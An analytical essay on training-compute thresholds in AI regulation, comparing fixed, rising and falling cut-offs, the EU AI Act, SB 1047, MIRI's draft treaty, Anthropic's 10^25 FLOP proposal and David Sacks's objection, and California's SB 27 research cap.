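The analogy is more convincing for uses that nobody advertises. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and marketing. A patient can show a general chatbot a photograph of a mole and get an opinion, but if the provider never offered the chatbot for diagnosis, it has none of the duties that a small company selling a skin-cancer classifier must meet. Above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the chatbot's developer must assess systemic risks, but these are large-scale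 harms and don't include one patient's wrong diagnosis.

General models currently have the heavier burden because the high-risk rules have not yet started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those rules because of delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. They now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as CV sorting, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

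The amendment also makes some specialised systems less likely to count as high-risk, because AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger someone. It extends some of the Act's existing relief for smaller companies to medium-sized ones that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small business. Neither change would take the skin-cancer classifier out of the high-risk category, since diagnosis is its whole purpose.

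## Thresholds that move over time

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because training runs keep growing and computation keeps getting cheaper. Some proposals would raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, which would exempt smaller models. Others would lower it as training becomes more efficient, which would eventually bring in small developers.

### How many models a fixed line will cover

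*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the fixed thresholds. It estimates the total compute that will be available for AI, then divides the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals).

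The forecast for 10^25 looks plausible, and perhaps low. As of about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that threshold and could not rule out another 22. GPT-4, the first of the 33, came out in March 2023, so the pace was about 15 a year. Even if that pace never increased, there would be about 84 by the end of 2028.

For 10^26, the best comparison is another forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projects about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, well inside Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts assume that developers will spread compute across large and small models much as they did in the past, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

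A firm count for the end of 2026 would be hard to produce. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 models and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they belong on the list. It estimates many of the other figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute.

### A line tied to the largest run

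Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule that covered every model whose compute was within a factor of ten of the largest model's when it was released would cover 6 to 35 new models a year, with a median that stays at 14 to 16 through 2028. A factor of about three would cover around 7 a year, and a factor of about 32 would cover 21 or 22.

The contrast with the fixed line is smaller than it appears, because 14 to 16 is a yearly count and 103 to 306 is a running total. Four years at the yearly rate add up to about 60 models, which is within the range for the fixed 10^26 line. A regulator would have a roughly constant number of new models to examine each year, but the total under supervision would still grow unless the duties ended once the threshold rose past a model.

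Epoch AI gets lower numbers. Historically, the median year has had only three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI's main projection is 11 such models in 2030, and its projections range from 3 to 56.

The largest model on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a line at one-tenth of the largest model's compute would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with a compute estimate are above it. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 would all be exempt if the line applied to old models as well as new ones.

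The result depends heavily on how much compute Grok-3 used, which is uncertain. If it actually used half as much, the line would be half as high and 13 models would be above it instead of six. Three of the six are also within 13% of the line, and no one can measure compute nearly that precisely from outside.

The line would also move in jumps. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest estimate on the list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok-3's release alone would have raised the line ninefold. This would have benefited a smaller company with a 10^25 FLOP model, even though its model would have been no safer than before.

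### A levy on models near the state of the art

The forum commenter who disputed Sammet and Wale's comparison with carbon taxes suggested a tax that moves in the same way. Any new model with at least 30% of the parameters of a state-of-the-art model would owe a levy proportional to its excess over that line. The commenter offered the details only as an illustration. If N is the model's parameter count and N* is the state of the art, the levy is

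T = t · max(N − 0.3·N*, 0)

At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 30% of the parameters has 9% of the compute, so this line is almost the same as Kumar and Manning's factor of ten.

If t is about $22 per million parameters, the levy on the 10^26 run is $14 million when the state of the art is another model of that size.

| Run | State of the art at the time | Levy | Share of chip bill |
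|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter language model | 10^26 FLOP | $0 | 0% |
| 10^25 run | 10^26 FLOP | $320,000 | 2% |
| 10^26 run | 10^26 FLOP | $14 million | 10% |
| First 10^27 run | 10^26 FLOP | $57 million | 4% |
| Second 10^27 run | 10^27 FLOP | $44 million | 3% |
| 10^26 run, a generation late | 10^27 FLOP | $1 million | 0.7% |

The levy spares small developers and nearly disappears for those a generation behind. It works less well at the frontier, where the commenter wanted to separate the first company to reach a new scale from those that follow, because the second company gets a discount of less than a quarter. The levy also shrinks relative to the cost of chips as runs grow, which is the usual problem with taxing parameters. Taxing compute instead would fix that.

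A tax like this also requires the regulator to know the size of the leading model, so developers would have to report it before the tax could take effect. The commenter put GPT-4 at around 100 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model that large on only 35 billion tokens of text, about a ninth of what the much smaller GPT-3 was trained on. The commenter's figure can't be right, but a tax office that believed it would have set the threshold at 30 trillion parameters and collected no tax.

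### A speed limit for the largest run

A 2023 post on LessWrong, a discussion site, proposed limiting growth in the size of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest training run has recently grown 4.6-fold a year.

The post modelled this on the climate movement's 2°C target, as a goal for governments and companies to agree on before working out how to enforce it. It also gave a ceiling for each year Y:

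log₁₀(C) < 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The ceiling for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 was already far above the ceiling when it came out and would not have been allowed until 2029. Grok-3 would not have been allowed until 2036.

This rule wouldn't burden small models, because it sets a maximum and puts no duties on anyone below it. It might also help small companies compete. The largest legal training run in 2026 would cost about $9 million in chip time, so a well-funded start-up could train a model as large as any of Google's. Large companies would still have more compute for experiments, which the rule doesn't limit.

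The main objection in the comments was "compute overhang", a stock of chips that could train a much larger model than the law allows. If the ceiling rises no faster than hardware improves, the overhang never shrinks, and anyone who breaks the rule or waits for its repeal can jump far ahead. One commenter therefore wanted the ceiling to grow slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Doubling every 18 months is only just fast enough, and because the ceiling would start so far below existing models, closing the gap would take many years.

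Another commenter thought the ceiling should start at the level the industry had already reached, since companies without a GPT-4 of their own would otherwise have to accept second-class status until 2029. Others pointed out that better algorithms would let models improve faster than their compute grew. They suggested measuring progress with a basket of benchmarks, as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods, and adjusting the compute limit to match. This adjustment could lower the ceiling if efficiency improved by more than 58% a year.

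### Fixing a level of capability

Early drafts of SB 1047 tried to account for better algorithms directly. As introduced in February 2024, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and models likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the words "in 2024" were a drafting leftover that the bill's author had agreed to remove.

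The April version of the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) again referred to a year, but in a different part of the rule. It covered a model trained in any year with more than 10^26 operations, or one trained with enough compute to be expected to match a model trained with that much in 2024.

The date fixes the required performance, and the compute needed to reach it falls every year. Without the date, the comparison would be with whatever 10^26 operations could achieve at the time, so the threshold would stay near 10^26. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the threshold drops to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by 2027. If it falls tenfold a year, the threshold drops to 10^23 FLOP by then, which is the EU's lower threshold.

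Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill but found this wording unclear. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, he asked that the text specify whether the comparison was with the best result anyone could reasonably expect from 10^26 operations in 2024 or with the weakest model trained with that many operations. The second reading would let one badly trained model lower the threshold for everyone. He also wanted an exact date, since methods improved during 2024.

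Another supporter of the bill, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, preferred to drop the performance test because benchmarks are easy to game. The supporter argued that a fixed compute threshold at least guarantees that covered models are expensive to train, because the price of computation falls more slowly than the amount of computation a given capability requires. From a small developer's point of view, this guarantee is the strongest argument for a fixed threshold. The legislature removed the performance test before passing the bill.

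### A ban that starts at 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, has proposed the lowest thresholds of any of these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. The ban would start at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the treaty.

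Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. This limit is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They don't expect models below it to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they want some margin in case algorithms improve.

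The limits also have to fit what inspectors can find. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips, running efficiently in a faster 8-bit number format, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore cross the lower limit, but crossing the upper one would be impractical.

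The 10^25 and 10^26 runs would be illegal. The developer of the 7-billion-parameter language model could go ahead only after submitting all its code and data and getting written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. It could use only techniques on an approved list. The two governments would fund the inspecting body, so the developer's main burdens would be delay and disclosure, but these are severe for a $120,000 project. The monitoring threshold corresponds to about $14,000 of chip time. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so many academics would have to move their chips or use them remotely.

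The small lab that adapts a model with 1 GB of medical text would not need approval, even if it used the model from the 10^26 run. It would need approval at about 7 GB with that model, but could use more than 800 GB with an 8-billion-parameter model, because the treaty counts the lab's own compute, which rises with the size of the model. The EU's one-third rule was designed to avoid this difference.

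The treaty's technical body could approve training runs above the ban's threshold for narrow models used in medical technology, self-driving cars and other applications that its director considers safe, unless either government objected. Without such approval, the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2, trained with about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal.

### How the treaty's limits would change

The technical body could propose new limits at any time, and the United States and China could each veto them. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately for 30 days. Tests on models from monitored runs would provide much of the evidence by showing whether training was becoming more efficient.

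Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year if research continues. To keep the same control over capabilities, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast. After three years, the allowance of 16 H100s would fall to 0.6 of an H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the limit would fall to the capacity of a single home computer after about three and a half to four and a half years.

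Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and don't want them to. They would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, so that the limits could stay roughly where they are. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A falling threshold can keep up with a steady trend, but not with an unexpected jump.

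Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes a limit that could fall. An international agency would set a maximum for computation and could lower it to compensate for better algorithms.

### Three years of rising and falling lines

Suppose two countries each start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP. One country keeps its threshold at a tenth of the largest run, which grows 4.6-fold a year. The other lowers its threshold over time to track a fixed level of capability. The dollar figures are the chip cost of a training run at the threshold, assuming the price of compute keeps halving every 2.1 years.

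| Year | Rising line | Falling line, threefold progress | Falling line, tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 FLOP ($14 million) | 10^25 FLOP ($14 million) | 10^25 FLOP ($14 million) |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^25 ($46 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 ($3.3 million) | 10^24 ($1 million) |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^26 ($150 million) | 1.1 × 10^24 ($800,000) | 10^23 ($72,000) |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^26 ($500 million) | 3.7 × 10^23 ($190,000) | 10^22 ($5,200) |

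In the first country, a developer who repeats the original 10^26 run in the third year has no duties. In the second, the 7-billion-parameter run crosses the threshold after a little over two years with tenfold progress, or after more than four with threefold progress. The number of developers affected would also rise steeply. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25.

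The first country is right to exempt models well behind the frontier if the danger comes mainly from pushing the frontier forward, or if society gets better at defending itself against each generation of models while the next one is in development.

But if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, a model that can guide an amateur through making a virus remains dangerous after larger models exist. A rising threshold also exempts new models from testing, even when they are more capable than any that existed at the start. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model just below the threshold in the third year would match one trained with about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP using the original methods, or 260 times the largest run at the start.

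The falling threshold avoids that mistake, but if the original 10^25 FLOP models turn out to be harmless, the second country will have supervised hundreds of small developers for no reason. Heavy duties would be hard to justify on such uncertain evidence, and a threshold that reaches $5,000 projects would be nearly impossible to enforce.

The April draft of SB 1047 combined the two sensibly. Its performance test would have lowered the threshold for coverage, but the draft also would have let developers claim an exemption from most duties if they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. A developer could have claimed the exemption before training if its model would be weaker than another exempt model, or than an uncovered model that was clearly harmless. Once a leading company had tested a model and found it safe, smaller companies could have trained weaker ones after filing a certificate.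 The range of exempt models would have grown as companies tested stronger models, and stopped growing when the tests found dangerous capabilities.

This makes a falling threshold much cheaper for small developers, but only while the tests are reliable and keep finding no problems. The early exemption also required a model to score lower than the tested model on every relevant benchmark. A covered model that specialised in programming might beat the tested model on one coding benchmark and lose on all the others, and its developer would still have had to do the safety testing itself.

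## The 2026 dispute over lowering the US cut-off to 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed that federal rules for AI developers start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the lower figure would hurt small developers. A California bill then combined 10^25 with a cap on research, and some of its strongest supporters complained that the cut-off would still be too lenient on the largest companies.

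### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) set out the rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have duties only if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test closes a gap in SB 53, which uses only a revenue test and so places few duties on a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. But the revenue test is narrower than California's because it counts only revenue from AI. A retailer with $10 billion in sales that trained a very large model for its own use would have no duties unless it also spent $1 billion on AI research.

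Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave example thresholds of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. Anthropic has since raised its revenue figure fivefold and lowered its compute figure tenfold.

The duties are heavier than SB 53's. A developer would have to test whether its models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, escape human control, or automate AI research. It would also have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, and certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework. If all this cost $10 million a year, five times the figure assumed earlier for SB 53, it would equal 71% of the chip bill for a start-up with one 10^25 run a year. But the size test exempts the start-up, and for a company just large enough to qualify, $10 million is 2% of AI revenue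 or 1% of research spending.

The spending test also works as a second, higher compute threshold. If a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and a tenth of the rest on its final training run, a $1 billion budget pays for a final run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with little revenue would therefore usually have no duties until its largest run was about five times the official cut-off. If the price of compute keeps halving every 2.1 years, the same budget will pay for a final run of 10^26 FLOP in about two years.

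### Most Claude models were below the existing line

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took much less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

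IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expected, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. As AI systems do more of the research into algorithms, models could improve faster even if training runs stay the same size. He still regards compute as essential to AI research, but he wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run.

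He also said that a cut-off at 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that because of it the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53.

This is unusually direct evidence, since frontier companies normally keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it had a competitive downside. But he didn't give a figure for any particular model, and the statement covers only released models. The charts Anthropic published the same day include three internal models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 describes the November one as a marked improvement on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

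Outsiders have tried to work out which models he meant. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below 10^26, while the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. He had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, and now considered a figure roughly a quarter of that. If other companies' models also took less compute than outsiders think, the earlier forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 are too high.

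If any Anthropic model is above 10^26 FLOP, the company is already covered, so lowering the cut-off to 10^25 would mainly bring in more of its models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than it affects most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he can't see their figures. He may be right about the number of models, but the lower cut-off could also cover new companies. A competitor whose largest run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP would go from having no duties to having all of them, while Anthropic would add a few models to reports it already had to write.

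### Sacks's objection

Sacks objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cut-off. He argued that rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore also apply to developers of much weaker ones, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than smaller rivals.

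The hundredfold gap is right only for the very largest models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated from Anthropic's chip supply that Claude Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. But most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed cut-off, if they exceeded it at all. Sacks spoke four days before McCandlish's disclosure.

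His point about small developers is wrong for the June proposal, which exempts them. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP for about $28 million. Even if it used ten times as much compute for research as for the final run, it would spend $280 million on chips, well short of $1 billion.

Sacks had first attacked a different document, a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but thought it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill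 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the final bill keeps the framework's size test, most of Silicon Valley would be exempt for some time.

The part of the argument about what would happen "eventually" is stronger. The framework would adjust the $500 million for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. A company that sells a coding assistant, earns $60 million a year and doubles its revenue annually would pass $500 million in a little over three years, when the chips for a 10^25 run might cost $5 million. Training its own model at that scale would then add $10 million in compliance costs, twice the cost of the run. The company could afford this, but it might prefer to stay below 10^25 or rent a model from Anthropic. In that case the rule would help the richest laboratories, much as Sacks fears, although the company it hurt would be fairly large.

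The wording also leaves unclear whether a developer must count compute that someone else used. The framework covers developers of models "requiring more than" 10^25 training FLOP. If a company downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it a little more, its version arguably required all of that compute. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting only the compute the developer itself used. The size test would exempt small laboratories under either reading, but a bank with a large AI budget might be covered.

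Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would prefer to discipline AI companies through product liability. Liability needs no compute threshold and costs a careful developer little until something goes wrong. But it does not exempt small developers, and one lawsuit could bankrupt a start-up. It also deters catastrophes poorly, since the damages would exceed anything the developer could pay.

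Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that independent evaluators could certify themselves, and that the government would need a court order to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would reduce the cost Sacks worries about, but mainly by making the audits worse. The draft would also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so weak duties above 10^25 would replace the state duties above 10^26. Cimino has since promised to revise the language on state law.

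### Who each version would cover

The table compares three possible rules using public estimates of compute, on the assumption that each model is new and its developer has no larger one. It leaves out the exact duties each rule would impose.

| Model | Estimated training compute | 10^26 alone | 10^25 alone | 10^25 with Anthropic's size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | About 10^27 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
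| xAI's Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably below 10^26 | Probably exempt | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Mistral Large 2 | Above 10^25 | Exempt | Covered | Depends on Mistral's revenue and spending |
| The start-up's model | 2 × 10^25 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, before later training | Exempt | Borderline | Borderline |
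| 7-billion-parameter language model | 8.4 × 10^22 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Sacks would have a good case if there were no size test, because the start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI. With a size test, lowering the cut-off mainly affects large companies' second-tier models and companies a step behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro is so close to the lower cut-off that a modest amount of reinforcement learning would put it over. Whether the rule covers it might also depend on its developer's spending or revenue, and an American regulator couldn't easily check those accounts.

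### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Training compute predicts capability well when developers all use similar methods, but their methods have been changing quickly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress. If the rest came from training runs growing 4.6-fold a year, a 60% share would mean that algorithms multiply the value of each FLOP about tenfold a year, which matches Anson Ho's estimate. An 80% share would mean about 450-fold, far outside his range, so the lower end is more plausible.

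Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, accounts for some of the change. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning contributed, but comparisons between particular models also suggest that it did.

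Some of those comparisons came out of a debate about replacing compute with another measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and suggested limits based partly on loss. Each laboratory would agree not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve and described the drawbacks of basing limits on loss.

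A limit on loss would fix one fault of a compute cut-off. If a better algorithm lets a small model predict text as well as a large one, the two have the same loss and the rule treats them alike. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his article, with capability scored on an index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
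|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, so a limit on loss would apply to it first, although o3 is much more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Developers can change the measured loss by adjusting the training setup or the format of the test, and each company measures it with its own code, so the figures aren't comparable between companies. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A compute cut-off at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, though it doesn't measure how much they improved the model.

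Distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a large "teacher", also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from a larger Mythos model. If a company trained a teacher with 10^27 FLOP and a student with 9 × 10^24, a rule that counted only the student's training would exempt the student. Large developers benefit most because they own the best teachers. Small developers can train on the outputs of a model they rent, but Anthropic wants developers to watch for unauthorised copying of that kind and report it to the government.

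Finally, the training total leaves out compute used when the model runs. A model with 290 billion parameters, the size assumed for the 10^25 run, needs about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP to write one token. A thousand attempts at a problem, at 100,000 tokens each, would take 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $80 of chip time at the speed assumed for training. The real cost would be several times higher, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. But submitting the best of the thousand answers could make the model much better at problems whose answers are easy to check.

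### A cap on research in SB 27

California's proposed SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, uses 10^25 for a more ambitious purpose. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 8 December 2026, and Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project analysed it in an article dated the next day. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

The bill's main limits apply only to companies above both 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion a year in frontier research spending, which includes staff pay. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of its compute that such a company could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The company would also have to wait after last changing a frontier model before using that model to automate its research. During the wait it could still train and test the model, run it for safety and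 security, and sell access to customers. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

These limits don't directly apply to small developers. A company spending $280 million a year on research could use all its compute for experiments and start using a new model the day it finished training. Like Calero's research-compute tax, the bill covers a company's research as a whole, but it uses a fixed share instead of a rising tax.

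Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Their version of the cap, set at 15%, would reduce that by more than three-quarters. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway period of AI improving AI) by about a year. Lifland and colleagues write that SB 27 could "quite optimistically" cause a delay of a year or so. They fear it may come too late, because one of them has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers.

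The company would also report its compute allocation, its models' capabilities and surveys of its employees. Independent verification of those reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, much would depend on the company's method of counting, which the bill lets each developer choose.

Suppose a company spends 20% of its chip time on research in a 16-bit number format and the rest serving customers in an 8-bit format, which lets the same chips do twice as many operations. If it counts operations at the chips' rated speed, research is only 11% of the total, which meets a 15% cap. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, where Nesov puts the 8-bit advantage at 4.4 times, the share falls to about 5%. A company with older chips and no spare 8-bit work couldn't lower its share this way, which is part of why Lifland and colleagues consider the measure unfair as well as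 easy to game.

### The exemption for models below 10^25

Lifland and colleagues are most worried that a frontier company could do its research with models below 10^25 FLOP, which neither limit covers. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model just below that threshold to beat the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

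How soon this happens depends on the size of the older model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a new 10^25 model matches an older one of size X once the gap between them, in months, reaches

12 × log(X/10^25) / log(g)

| Older model | Threefold progress a year | Tenfold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
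| 10^26 FLOP | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 50 months | 24 months | 13 months |

With tenfold progress and a waiting period of six months, the exemption would defeat the rule for a company whose best older model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would make little difference at first to a company with a year-old 10^27 model, since that model would still be better than any new model below the cut-off. Distillation would shorten the time before the exemption defeats the rule, while methods that mainly help large runs would lengthen it. McCandlish's disclosure makes the worry more plausible because it suggests that some very capable models are already not far above 10^25.

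The research cap could be easier to avoid. A company with $20 billion of compute and a 15% cap could spend $3 billion on frontier research. If work on smaller models didn't count, it could spend another $5 billion on about 360 training runs just below 10^25 FLOP, then apply the methods it discovered to one large run. Laboratories already do most of their research in experiments smaller than their final runs, so they wouldn't have to change their habits much.

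The same loophole affects which companies the cap covers. According to Lifland and colleagues, the $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10^25. A company could move enough of its work to smaller models to fall below $1 billion, and then the cap wouldn't apply to its large models either.

An earlier proposal from the same group, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, had no such gap. Published in August, it suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Everything else, whatever the size of the model, had to fit into the remaining 5%. A minimum for permitted uses is harder to get around than a maximum for "frontier" research, because a company gains nothing by relabelling an experiment as small. The proposal's version of the waiting period was also stricter, because only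 AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research, with no exception for small ones.

### Small models made by large developers

An exemption by model size protects small developers because they can't afford large models. It also protects any large developer that can get what it wants from a small model, which gets easier as algorithms improve. Lowering the cut-off from 10^26 to 10^25 delays the problem by about a year if algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, or about two years if they become three times more efficient. Lowering it again and again would eventually cover university groups and the 7-billion-parameter model.

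SB 27 could avoid this by dropping the exemption for small models and keeping the $1 billion spending test, which would have to count research on models of every size. Small developers would still be exempt, since none of them spends $1 billion. Narrow models would need separate protection, because a company like Google DeepMind would otherwise have to fit its protein research under the cap. The bill already requires a frontier model to be a foundation model, and keeping that requirement while dropping the compute figure would probably protect narrow models.

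Under Anthropic's framework, a qualifying developer's six-monthly risk report must discuss every model it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, regardless of size. But a company whose models were all below 10^25 would have no duties, even with $100 billion in revenue. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, suggests eventually adding a capability threshold, and wants a government agency to review the criteria every year. A capability threshold would cover a small model efficient enough to reach it, but someone would have to test models before their developers could know whether they were covered.

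Exempting developers by size has its own loophole. Lifland and colleagues point out that a start-up could do AI research with a frontier company's newest model, without a waiting period and without using up that company's research allowance. If the frontier company then bought the results, or the start-up itself, the cap would have achieved little. The August proposal would have made companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. A similar rule for research results would help, though honest start-ups would lose some of their best customers.

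A size test also doesn't deal with a small company that makes a dangerous model by itself. In the discussion of McCandlish's figures, backslashN feared that unmonitored computing clusters might already be enough to make one, or might be soon. Nesov thought it depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities needed. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods developed since are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP, or about $140 million of chip time. Few small developers can pay that today. Another year of tenfold progress and cheaper chips would cut the price to about $10 million, and a start-up that paid it would be exempt under both Anthropic's size test and SB 27.
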